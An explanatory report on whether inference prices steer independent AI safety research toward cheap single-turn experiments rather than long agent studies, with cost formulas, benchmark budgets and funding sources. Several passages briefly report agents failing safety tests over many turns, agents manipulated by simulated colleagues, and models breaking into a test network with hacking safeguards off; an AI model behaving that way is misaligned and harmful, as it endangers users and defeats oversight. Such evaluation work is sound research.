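# Do inference costs push independent AI safety research toward cheap single-turn experiments?

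## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

AI safety research studies how AI systems come to behave in harmful or unintended ways, and how to prevent it. Some of this research happens inside the companies that build the leading models, while independent researchers work at universities and non-profits, in fellowship programmes, or on individual grants. They often rent the models they study, so the cost of running a trained model, called the inference cost, comes out of their own budgets. Studying a model as it works through a long task costs far more than asking it one question. The claim is that this price difference pushes independent researchers toward short prompts, small models and fixed question sets, and that they miss something important as a result.

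### Two ways to ask one question

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model will do something harmful when it ought to decline.

The cheap way to test whether a model refuses harmful requests is to write 1,000 of them, send each one to the model on its own, and score whether it complied or refused. This is a single-turn experiment because each exchange ends after one reply. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used this design. It took 132 harmful prompts from an existing test set and 68 from a large collection of real chatbot conversations, then sent all 200 to each of 16 models, which produced 3,200 answers to compare.

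In the expensive kind of experiment, the researcher builds a simulated office with email, shared files and colleagues who send messages, leaves the model to work there for hours, and then checks whether it did any harm along the way, possibly without being asked to. This is called a long-horizon study because the model works through many steps before anyone scores it.

Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI built a simulated office of this kind for *OpenAgentSafety*, though with shorter tasks. The model had a working command line, a web browser, a file system, and private copies of websites for sharing files and storing code. Simulated colleagues and customers wrote to it, some with manipulative aims. After each of the 356 tasks, a script inspected the files and databases for damage, such as a deleted or leaked document. A second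 model also checked the log for harmful attempts that had failed.

A system that can work like this is an agent, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as an AI system that can plan toward goals, carry out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. The language model inside it only takes in and produces text. Ordinary software, which researchers call the scaffold, does the rest. In *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, the scaffold is every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than model output: the standing instructions, the code that passes the model's requests to its tools, and the code that picks the final answer out of the model's text.

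A rollout is an agent's attempt at one task, from first prompt to last action. The refusal study yields one observation per prompt, while the office study yields one per rollout, which can take dozens or hundreds of calls to the model.

Model providers usually bill by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The researcher pays for the tokens the model reads as well as the ones it writes. In a rollout, the input to each step includes the earlier steps, so the researcher pays for the model to read much of the same text many times.

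A single-turn experiment is not necessarily cheap if it uses a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Reasoning models*, says that this working is hidden from customers but billed as output. OpenAI's help pages also warn that the length of a prompt does not predict how much a model will write in response, so a researcher who asks a one-line question may be billed for pages of working.

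The contrast between the two designs matters more as people move beyond asking models one question at a time. *State of AI* (2026) describes a shift from single-turn text toward work with many steps and tools. It analyzes 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

### Three economies that need not go together

"Cheap experiment" can mean at least three different things, and it is easy to run them together.

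A researcher can save money by using a small model. Many small models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own hardware without paying its developer per token. A researcher can also save by keeping prompts short and taking one answer to each, or by using a static benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items and scoring rules used for every model.

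HarmBench is a typical static benchmark of 400 requests designed to draw out harmful behaviour, and a model passes an item by refusing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) audited it without rerunning the models, because HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests, had already published a score for every model on every item. The paper counted an item as passed only if two AI judges both gave the reply full marks. By that standard, models passed 67 percent of the time on HarmBench, against 92 to 94 percent on HELM Safety's other tests of harmful refusal, where the high scores leave little room to distinguish a good model from a better one.

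A study can save money in one of these ways without using the others. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* used short prompts but sent them to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, as well as to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that runs on modest hardware. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) has a fixed set of 180 tasks and fixed scoring rules, so it is a static benchmark by any ordinary definition. But its tasks take about 57 turns each and put an agent in a simulated bank, law firm or consultancy with an average of 175 files.

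Researchers can also reduce the cost of a long task by using a cheaper model. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain et al., 2026) has an agent run a start-up for a simulated year, over hundreds of turns, with $200,000 in starting capital. Claude Opus 4.6 ended with $1.27 million on average, while GLM-5 ended with $1.21 million at an eleventh of the inference cost. The benchmark tests planning rather than safety, but switching models would save money in a long safety experiment in the same way.

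The three also save different things. Short prompts reduce the number of tokens, and small models reduce the price per token. A static benchmark mostly saves people's time, because somebody else has already written and checked the items, but reusing it doesn't make inference cheaper. So if independent researchers rely heavily on static benchmarks, inference prices may have little to do with it. Similarly, a researcher may pick a small open-weight model because it is cheap, or because anyone can inspect and alter its internals.

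### The streetlight effect

The worry behind the claim is much older than AI. The streetlight effect, the habit of searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be, takes its name from a joke. A posting titled *Joke* on a linguists' mailing list reproduces a version from the October 1932 issue of the magazine *Boys' Life*, in which a Mr Snoop is hunting for a five-dollar bill. He admits he lost it on the next block, but says the light is better here. By 1945 a joke dictionary had the version most people know, in which a policeman questions a drunk under a lamppost. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied the idea to research in 1964, calling it "the principle of the drunkard's search".

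*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) applies the same idea to AI. Explicit bias in a model's answers is usually easy to spot, but most of AI's effects on society are hard to predict from a laboratory. A government that acts only on solid evidence will therefore tend to neglect some problems simply because they are difficult to study.

The best-known version of the charge within AI safety comes from John Wentworth, who researches alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he wrote that the large majority of AI safety researchers are "streetlighting", meaning that they work on easy problems rather than the plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival.

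He explains this mainly by selection. Suppose Alice and Bob are newcomers on short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even where people cannot check the report. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. He gets some toy results, so he continues and his funders keep funding him, though they can't easily tell whether his results make any difference to survival. If this happens across a field, most of the people who remain will be like Bob.

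Wentworth adds a second mechanism, which he calls flinching away. A newcomer glimpses the core difficulty of a problem, sees no way to start on it, and switches to something easier almost without noticing.

Wentworth's argument establishes less than its fame might suggest. He says he takes the streetlighting as given and is only trying to explain it, and he points to other essays for the case that it is happening. He also concedes that, on his selection model, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

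His critics build on that concession. A reviewer who returned to Wentworth's post about a year later held that much of what he calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". If nobody can make headway on a problem, working on a neighbouring one where headway is possible may be the best use of a career. Defenders of incremental work often cite the history of AI. ChatGPT was a fine-tuned GPT-3, GPT-3 was a scaled-up GPT-2, and the same pattern goes back through a long series of modest steps, few of which looked like attempts to solve the hard part of intelligence. On this view, if the hard part of alignment needs insights that are far out of reach, researchers can only start with the steps within reach and accept that most of their work won't be part of the chain that leads to a solution.

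Leo Gao commented on the post that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth accepted this but complained that in alignment the bad work is also the work that spreads.

Wentworth's argument doesn't support the claim about inference prices, though. He is complaining about easy problems in general, not the price of tokens. If anything, his examples count against the claim, since Alice can work on her problem with pen and paper, at almost no inference cost, while Bob may well need to run models to get his toy results. Even if tokens were free, Bob would still be the one with results to show. An expensive agent study could also be streetlighting in Wentworth's sense, if it measured something easy that was not a bottleneck.

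The selection mechanism does carry over, with "cheap" in place of "easy". A newcomer who can afford 3,000 single answers will probably have a paper by the end of a short grant, while one whose money runs out after twenty rollouts may have nothing to publish and no next grant. This explanation is plausible, but it differs from Wentworth's and needs its own evidence.

### Four links

For inference prices to be distorting independent safety research, four things have to be true:

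1. Studying an agent costs much more than a single-turn experiment on the same question.
2. The cost is more than independent researchers can pay.
3. They respond by choosing cheaper designs, and not by raising more money or doing fewer studies.
4. The cheaper designs miss things that matter.

The claim requires all four conditions to hold, which is less likely than it looks. Someone who gives each condition an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 41 percent chance.

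The cost gap seems the safest of the four, but its size depends on whether one measures cost per observation or per thing learned. A rollout costs more than an answer, but it contains many decisions rather than one, so the gap could be much smaller per thing learned.

Agent studies could cost far more than single-turn experiments and still be affordable. If one experiment costs a hundred times as much as another, but both cost less than a week of the researcher's salary, the difference shouldn't much affect which one they choose. Independent researchers do run some agent studies. *OpenAgentSafety* came from a university and a non-profit institute, and Yang and colleagues, most of them academics, tested 12 leading models. But well-equipped university groups may be a poor guide to what a lone researcher on a six-month grant can afford.

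Researchers can also respond to high costs by running fewer conditions instead of switching to shorter tasks. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 44 office tasks using imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other services. The team wanted to test 11 pairings of a model with a scaffold under four settings each, but ran only 33 of the 44 conditions, explaining that "frontier models are expensive" and that those 33 were enough for their main comparisons. They kept the long tasks and still ran 7,224 trials, with five attempts at each task in each condition. Such examples may be unrepresentative, since a researcher who gave up on an agent study because of its price would leave no paper. Still, this one shows that high agent costs don't necessarily lead researchers to run single-prompt experiments.

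It is also hard to infer the effect of prices from the designs researchers choose. Single-turn experiments are cheaper, but they are also easier to build, score and repeat, so we would expect the literature to contain many of them even if prices had no effect.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether the cheap designs miss anything. *ConflictBench* (2026), which tests what agents do when human and AI interests conflict, found that agents that gave well-behaved answers in single-turn tests often failed to keep doing so over many turns. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusal rates in single exchanges and multi-step agent runs across eight models, and found an average difference of only 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four models refused more often in the multi-step runs and four less often. According to the paper, this was not a controlled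 comparison because the two tests were built separately.

These results may not conflict. A model can recognise an openly harmful request as soon as it reads it, so a single prompt may capture most of the relevant behaviour. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe a different kind of failure, in which each step an agent took was safe on its own but the steps together led to an unsafe outcome. Single-prompt experiments could not have detected this failure, whatever their budget.

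## How much more does an agent study cost than a single-turn one?

The inference bill for an experiment is five numbers multiplied together:

cost of the study = items × repeats × models × conditions × cost per run

Items are the prompts or tasks in the test. Repeats are the attempts at each item, and researchers need them because a model can act differently each time. Conditions are the versions of the set-up that researchers compare, such as instructions with and without a warning. A run is one answer in a single-turn experiment and one rollout in an agent study. A researcher can use the same first four numbers in both designs, so most of the difference in price comes from the last.

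### Why long runs cost more than their length suggests

Because an agent rereads its history at every turn, the reading mounts up quickly. If the starting prompt is s tokens long and each turn adds d tokens of replies and tool results, the model reads s tokens on the first turn, s + d on the second and s + 2d on the third. Over T turns this adds up to:

tokens read = sT + dT(T − 1)/2

The second part grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so doubling the length of a run nearly quadruples the reading. The output only doubles, because the model writes each reply once.

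Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026, cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, according to *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, a guide from eesel, a company that sells customer-service software. At those prices, a single 500-token prompt with a 500-token reply costs 1.5 cents, most of it for the reply.

An agent might work for 50 turns from a starting prompt of 3,000 tokens, with each turn adding 2,000 tokens to the history, 500 of them written by the model. Over the run, the model reads 2.6 million tokens and writes 25,000. This costs about $13.60, including $13 for reading.

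These sizes are realistic and possibly low. Anthropic's *Pricing* page puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, and the definitions of Anthropic's browser tools add about 6,600 tokens to a request before the agent acts. A long document adds much more, with the same page putting a 500-kilobyte research paper at about 125,000 tokens. An agent that opened one on turn 10 of 50 would reread it 40 times, adding 5 million tokens, or $25.

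Few researchers need to pay that much, because providers offer a discount called prompt caching. They store the history the model has already processed and charge less when the next request repeats it. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price, the 50-turn run costs about $2.40, because only 101,000 of the 2.6 million tokens are new and charged at full price. Anthropic also charges 25 percent extra for putting text into the cache, which brings the total to about $2.50.

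The discount applies only if the agent sends its next request before the cache expires. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, and a one-hour cache costs more to fill. An agent that waits ten minutes for a slow program to finish can lose the cached copy, and the researcher then pays to process the entire history again.

Here is how the same agent's costs grow as the run gets longer, at the same prices and without the charge for filling the cache:

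| Turns | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120,000 | $0.73 | $0.28 |
| 50 | 2.6 million | $13.63 | $2.38 |
| 100 | 10.2 million | $52.25 | $7.25 |
| 200 | 40.4 million | $204.50 | $24.50 |

Caching makes rereading much cheaper, but the cost still grows faster than the number of turns. Going from 50 turns to 200 multiplies the cost with caching by ten. A scaffold that summarises or deletes old steps would slow this growth, though it might also change what the agent does.

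Rereading also makes up most of the cost in practice. In *Two Meters*, the developer paddo (2026) priced ten days of coding work with an agent at Anthropic's list rates. Over 8,002 turns with Claude Fable 5, cached rereading made up 67 percent of the cost. This is one person's usage, but the share is close to what the formula gives for long runs.

### From one run to a whole study

A study with 200 items, five repeats, four models and one condition requires 4,000 runs. At the illustrative prices, the single-turn version costs $60. The 50-turn agent version costs $54,500 without caching and about $9,500 with it, so even with caching it costs about 160 times as much as the single-turn version.

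Prices have moved since Opus 5. The next table applies the same arithmetic to list prices from late 2026, which come from Anthropic's price list, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page and the price table in OpenAI's help pages. It assumes that all 4,000 runs use one model, and it includes a 25 percent charge for filling the cache. (OpenAI lists that charge for GPT-6 Astra, and the table assumes the same for GPT-6 Sol.)

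| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | One short prompt | One 50-turn run, cached | 4,000 short prompts | 4,000 runs of 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.03 | $5.01 | $120 | $20,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.024 | $2.51 | $96 | $10,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.012 | $1.50 | $48 | $6,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.006 | $1.00 | $24 | $4,000 |
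| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0003 | $0.06 | $1.20 | $225 |

For every model in the table, the agent study costs between 100 and 190 times as much as the single-turn one. The choice of model affects cost about as much as the choice of design does. An agent study on Haiku 5.5 costs $225, less than twice the price of a single-turn study on GPT-6 Astra. So a researcher with a few hundred dollars can afford to run an agent on thousands of long tasks, but not one of the best agents. Whether that is good enough depends on the research question, since a weak model may get stuck long before it reaches the situation the researcher wanted to see.

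The table leaves out a discount that favours short prompts. Anthropic charges half price for requests that customers submit in bulk and can wait for. This suits 4,000 independent questions but not an agent, because each of an agent's turns has to wait for the result of the one before. Anthropic also doesn't offer the discount on agent sessions that it hosts. Halving the price of the prompts raises the ratio for Opus 5.5 from about 125 to about 250.

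These ratios all compare a whole run with a single answer. The gap is much smaller per decision. A 50-turn run on Opus 5.5 contains 50 replies at 3 cents each, against 1.2 cents for a short prompt, so each decision costs only 2.5 times as much. But that figure understates the cost of an agent study, because many of the 50 decisions will be routine, such as opening a file, and they all depend on what happened earlier in the run. A researcher who wants to know whether an agent ever leaks a document during a task gets one observation per run, and pays the full 125 times as much for it. Studying how often the agent checks a file before deleting it may yield several observations per run, at a much lower cost for each.

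### Hidden reasoning narrows the ratio and widens the bill

The earlier examples leave out the hidden reasoning that reasoning models produce. Suppose the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning at every call, and the scaffold then drops that reasoning from the history. At the illustrative prices, the single prompt costs 6.5 cents and the cached 50-turn run costs $4.88, or 75 times as much, down from about 160 times without reasoning. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning per call, they cost 26.5 cents and $14.88, a ratio of 56. The more the model reasons, the closer the ratio gets to 50, the number of turns, because the cost of reasoning is proportional to the number of calls, while the cost of rereading the history grows faster.

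With 10,000 tokens of working per call, the 4,000 single prompts cost about $1,060 and the 4,000 agent runs about $59,500. The ratio has fallen by two-thirds, but that doesn't help anyone who has to pay for an agent study, because the difference in dollars has grown sixfold.

A single reply can occasionally cost more than a whole rollout. A 128,000-token reply, the longest GPT-6 Astra can write, would cost $6.40, while the 50-turn rollout with short replies costs $5.01 on the same model. Researchers who want to keep costs down therefore have to limit the length of the reasoning as well as the number of turns.

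### What agent evaluations have cost in practice

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the largest public record of agent costs, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000 at September 2025 prices, or $1.84 each. They used about 2.5 billion tokens, or roughly 115,000 per rollout, which is closer to the ten-turn run in the first table than to the 50-turn one.

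The average covers models with very different prices. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive in the study, cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) later added up the costs on the leaderboard and found a total of $46,000 for 242 agent-benchmark pairs, with a median of about $800 to run one agent on eight of the benchmarks. The $46,000 comes from the same leaderboard as the $40,000, after the team had added more runs, so it isn't an independent reproduction, although it is sometimes cited as one.

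*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, collects the range of prices for taking one agent through a whole benchmark once:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | $0.31 to $180 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces the results of 45 papers from their code | $2 to $510 |
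| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software bugs | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web searches and reasoning | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| PaperBench | Rebuilds 20 machine-learning papers from scratch | about $9,500 |

The highest GAIA cost doesn't account for savings from caching, so a careful researcher might have paid far less. That agent answered only 28.5 percent of the questions correctly, while a different one got 57.6 percent for $1,686. On a web-browsing benchmark, one pairing of model and scaffold scored 40 percent for $1,577 and another scored 42 percent for $171.

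Scaffolds account for much of this. The article reports that a project called Exgentic spent $22,000 comparing agent set-ups and found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks. In the formula, a scaffold affects the number of turns, the length of the starting prompt, and how much text each tool call adds. A wasteful scaffold could easily cost a researcher more than switching to a cheaper model would save. So some of the high published costs reflect poor choices of set-up rather than what an agent study has to cost.

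PaperBench shows another expense that the formula leaves out, the cost of grading. Running OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. A second model then graded the results against 8,316 criteria, which added $1,320. With o1 as the grader, this step would have cost about $830 per paper, more than twice as much as the attempt itself. OpenAI also made a reduced version that doesn't run the agent's code, which brings the total down to about $4,200. Grading usually costs less than this. At the illustrative prices, having a judge model read the log of the 50-turn run once adds about 50 cents.

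Mistakes also cost more in an agent study. Kapoor and colleagues had to throw away results they had already paid for after discovering that one of their customer-service scaffolds had been leaking test data to the agents. A bug in a single-turn study wastes $60, and the researcher can rerun the study the same afternoon.

Single-turn testing has not always been cheap either. HELM, a broad set of single-turn tests that Stanford released in 2022, cost between $85 and $10,926 per model for the models the team rented. According to the article, the whole exercise, with 30 models and 42 kinds of test, cost roughly $100,000 including computing time, more than twice the price of the agent leaderboard. HELM was expensive because it had so many items. Researchers have since found that they can shrink static benchmarks much further than agent benchmarks without changing how the models rank.

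### Repeats

The $40,000 leaderboard ran each combination of agent and benchmark once. Eight runs of each would have cost roughly $320,000, by the article's estimate, and running a single agent on PaperBench eight times would cost more than $75,000.

Running each task eight times shows how consistently an agent succeeds. On one customer-service benchmark, according to the article, an agent's success rate can drop from 60 percent on a single attempt to 25 percent if it has to succeed on all eight. The second number, which can't be measured with a single pass, may matter more to somebody deciding whether to trust an agent with real customers.

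Those two figures also suggest which repeats are worth paying for. If the agent had a 60 percent chance on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row on fewer than 2 percent of them. It managed this on 25 percent, so it must nearly always get many tasks right, and repeating those adds little. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has released a tool called optstop that cuts such repeats. According to AISI, it keeps repeating tests whose results are still uncertain and stops repeating those whose estimates are precise or stable enough.

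Repeats multiply the cost of single-turn and agent studies alike, so the ratio between them stays the same, but they change which design a given budget can cover. With eight repeats instead of one, a $12 single-turn study costs $96 and a $1,900 agent study costs more than $15,000.

Researchers who can't afford many runs get very rough estimates. In an earlier test, AISI gave several models about ten attempts each at The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack three times out of ten, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 percent for its true success rate. Narrowing the interval to five points either side of the estimate would take about 320 attempts. At the illustrative prices, 100 million input tokens cost $50 if nearly all of them come from the cache and $500 if none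 do, so 320 attempts could cost between $16,000 and $160,000.

When results are lopsided, a study can show the difference between models with fewer than 320 attempts. AISI's next major test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with stronger defences and no planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, with their safeguards against hacking switched off. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

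*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest of its 12 runs cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. For $429, a researcher could send GPT-6 Astra about 14,000 short prompts. A study with 4,000 runs at $168 each would cost $672,000, but AISI had no reason to do one. The 12 GPT-6.2 Astra runs probably cost around $2,000 in all, while designing, building and securing the network took five months, so tokens may well be one of the smaller expenses in a test like this.

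### Falling prices and rising bills

Most of the leaderboard and PaperBench figures come from models that are now well out of date, and prices have since fallen a lot. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. The price of rereading cached tokens has dropped even faster on some models. It was $1.00 per million for Fable 5 and $0.25 for Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page now lists $0.20, with lower input and output prices as well. The 50-turn run would have cost $5.01 on Fable 5 and costs $2.51 on Fable 5.2.

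List prices understate the change, because newer models also do more for the same money. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (2025), Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch AI measured the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, such as GPT-4's level on a set of PhD-level science questions, and found that it falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Even at the slowest of those rates, a $9,500 study would cost about $1,060 a year later. Cottier warned that the range was very wide and that prices might not keep falling this fast.

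The philosopher Toby Ord asked in December 2025 whether the cost of agents might be rising. He started from the time horizon, which the non-profit METR defines as the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Time horizons had been growing exponentially, but hardly anyone was asking what it cost to reach them. Ord divided the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it, which gives an hourly rate that can be compared with a wage.

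He read these rates off a METR chart that showed how far each model got as spending rose. Each model had a point where its hourly rate was lowest, and these lowest rates ranged from about 40 cents for Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Beyond that point, models became much more expensive. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At the limit of its abilities, o3 cost $350 an hour and still failed half the time. Models on the chart with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly rates.

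Ord himself called this only moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising. The chart covered a handful of models, the correlation was weak, and METR's prices for some OpenAI models were estimates that may have been too high. He also compared models without plotting their costs against their release dates, and all of the models are now old. But the shape of the curves matters for safety research whatever the trend over time, because it means an agent is most expensive when it works near the limit of its abilities.

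Cottier and Ord can both be right, because Cottier asks what it costs to do last year's task, while Ord asks what it costs to do the hardest task the latest model can manage. The first cost can fall quickly while the second rises. Suppose token prices drop to a quarter of their old level, and researchers move from 50-turn tasks to 200-turn ones because the new models can handle them. Based on the first table, the cached cost of a run goes from $2.38 to about $6.10, so the study costs about two and a half times as much despite the cheaper tokens.

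AISI's hacking tests show both effects within a single year. On Zero Energy, the cost of a typical successful run fell by about 60 percent from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. But AISI was only using that network because a model had beaten The Last Ones in April, and an easier test could no longer separate the best models. Two models have now solved Zero Energy, so separating the next ones will require an even harder test, and probably a longer one.

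How much an independent researcher has to pay therefore depends heavily on whether the question requires the newest models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes an AISI analysis which found that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months and are much cheaper to run. A delay of half a year does no harm to some studies but defeats the purpose of others. Cottier argues for paying the high early price, which he thought might come to millions of dollars a year for thorough testing, because a capability that is expensive today will soon be cheap enough for almost anyone to use, and will already be widespread by the time the study is affordable.

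## Is money what holds outside researchers back?

An agent study with 4,000 runs of 50 turns each on GPT-6 Astra costs about $20,000, while 4,000 single prompts to the same model cost about $120. Some outside researchers live on $20,000 for half a year, and others work for organisations for which that is a minor expense, so the price can't affect them all the same way.

### The bill next to a salary

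A researcher's pay is a good yardstick for inference costs because a funder has already agreed to spend it. A funder who spends $100,000 a year on a researcher will probably agree to another $5,000 for tokens, but another $100,000 would pay for a second researcher.

CBAI, which runs an AI safety fellowship near Harvard, pays its fellows $8,000 for ten weeks and provides housing. The pay is equivalent to $41,600 a year, a reasonable stand-in for a graduate student's stipend. MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, is offering $6,400 a month for its winter 2027 fellowship, or $76,800 a year. Anthropic offered $3,850 a week to fellows starting in May and July 2026, or about $200,000 a year.

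A university group might spend $500,000 a year on a professor's time, a postdoctoral researcher and a few students, though this figure is an assumption and real groups vary widely. The *Funders* page of Epoch AI, a large non-profit, lists $22.7 million in general support from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026, about a third of a three-year award.

Adding 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning to every turn raises the cost of a run on GPT-6 Astra from $5 to $30 (last column of this table).

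| Who pays | Yearly pay or budget | 4,000 short prompts ($120) | 4,000 agent runs ($20,000) | 4,000 agent runs with long reasoning ($120,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | $41,600 | 0.3% | 48% | 288% |
| MATS fellow | $76,800 | 0.2% | 26% | 156% |
| Anthropic fellow | $200,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 60% |
| University group | $500,000 | 0.02% | 4% | 24% |
| Epoch AI | $22.7 million | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

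A student can't run the $20,000 study without a grant, but could run a smaller one. Two hundred runs with GPT-6 Astra cost $1,000. If each run uses a different task and the agent misbehaves in about half the runs, the student can estimate the rate of misbehavior to within about seven percentage points.

That budget is much less adequate for studying rare behaviour. If the agent never misbehaves in 200 runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 1.5 percent (at 95 percent confidence). The same $1,000 buys about 33,000 short prompts, and seeing no misbehaviour in any of them would put the rate below about 1 in 11,000. Price therefore limits students most when they are looking for rare failures in the best models, and much less when they can use a weaker model.

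The university group could probably find $20,000 once or twice a year, but paying for the $120,000 study would mean employing roughly one fewer researcher. Neither cost should determine which design Epoch AI chooses.

### Fellowships now pay for agent studies

Fellows at the larger programmes don't have to pay for experiments out of their stipends, because they get a separate budget for compute (computing power and model fees). These budgets have grown fast. MATS gave its summer 2026 fellows $12,000 for 12 weeks, or $1,000 a week. In the autumn, it raised this to $8,000 a month, about $1,850 a week. Technical fellows in winter 2027 can get up to $16,000 a month, about $3,700 a week.

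At late-2026 prices, the summer budget would not have covered the $20,000 study. A winter fellow who gets the full amount will have about $44,000 over 12 weeks, enough to run the study twice. Fellows will probably spend some of that money on AI assistants, because even those on non-technical tracks can get $8,000 a month.

Fellows at Anthropic get about $15,000 a month for four months. They choose among project ideas pitched by Anthropic's researchers and shape the project with a mentor, so Anthropic has some influence over how the money is used. The money pays for more than question sets. Earlier fellows put 16 leading models into simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship running from September 2026 to February 2027, with a stipend, compute and credits but no access to internal systems. The announcement gives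 no amounts.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, although it projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish one in 2026. Giving each of them a $44,000 compute budget would cost between $88 million and $110 million, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit to the field this year.

### Credits for everyone else

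A researcher without a fellowship can ask AI companies for free credits. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits, to be used within 12 months on publicly available models. Applicants need a post at a university, research organisation or non-profit, so someone working alone on a personal grant doesn't qualify. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and issues the credits about four to six weeks later. Anyone who just misses a review can wait more than four months.

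The programme may have ended. OpenAI's application page showed it as open in August 2026, but in mid-September *OpenAI for Startups*, a page on a third-party site that tracks such offers, listed it as discontinued.

A $1,000 credit pays for the 4,000 short prompts on GPT-6 Astra eight times over, but for only 5 percent of the agent study. A student who plans a project around this credit has a good reason to choose short prompts, or at least a much smaller agent study, even if nobody at OpenAI meant to encourage that. With long reasoning, at 10,000 tokens per answer, even the short prompts would cost about $2,100, which is more than the credit covers.

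Anthropic has a similar scheme for AI safety and alignment research, the External Researcher Access Program. According to the company's help pages in 2025, it offered free credits but no access to unreleased models. Anthropic also has a programme for scientists. *Expanding support for scientists* offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, and any researcher may apply. The full amount would pay for 4,000 agent runs on Claude Fable 5.2 five times over. But the programme supports people who use Claude to make scientific discoveries, so a study of how Claude misbehaves might not qualify.

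Google's Gemini Academic Program offers university staff and PhD students credits and higher limits on how fast they can send requests. *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* lists safety evaluations among the work Google particularly wants to support. It doesn't specify an amount, and Google can withdraw both the credits and the higher limits at its discretion.

The companies also give away or discount subscriptions. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announced free access for 100,000 researchers, and Anthropic is opening 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists. A subscription can help someone write code or analyse results, but it is a poor way to run an experiment thousands of times. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) tested models through their chat interfaces and found that this saved some money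 but took extra engineering to manage sessions and keep data collection stable.

Public computing schemes mostly serve AI research in general. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource has provided computing power, data and models since a pilot began in January 2024. Granted AI's *$195 Billion in One Month* reports that 28 companies and other private partners contributed to the pilot, and that the National Science Foundation is offering $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre. Free computing time is most useful to people who run open-weight models themselves, since it doesn't cover what OpenAI charges for 4,000 runs of GPT-6 Astra.

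Credits also run out, which matters to anyone who wants to repeat a study on next year's models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined 12 African AI evaluation projects and found that all depended on time-limited resources. The team behind IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, relied on five short-term sources of computing. None of the five benchmarking projects in the study reported having secured computing beyond the project itself.

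### Plenty of money, unevenly spread

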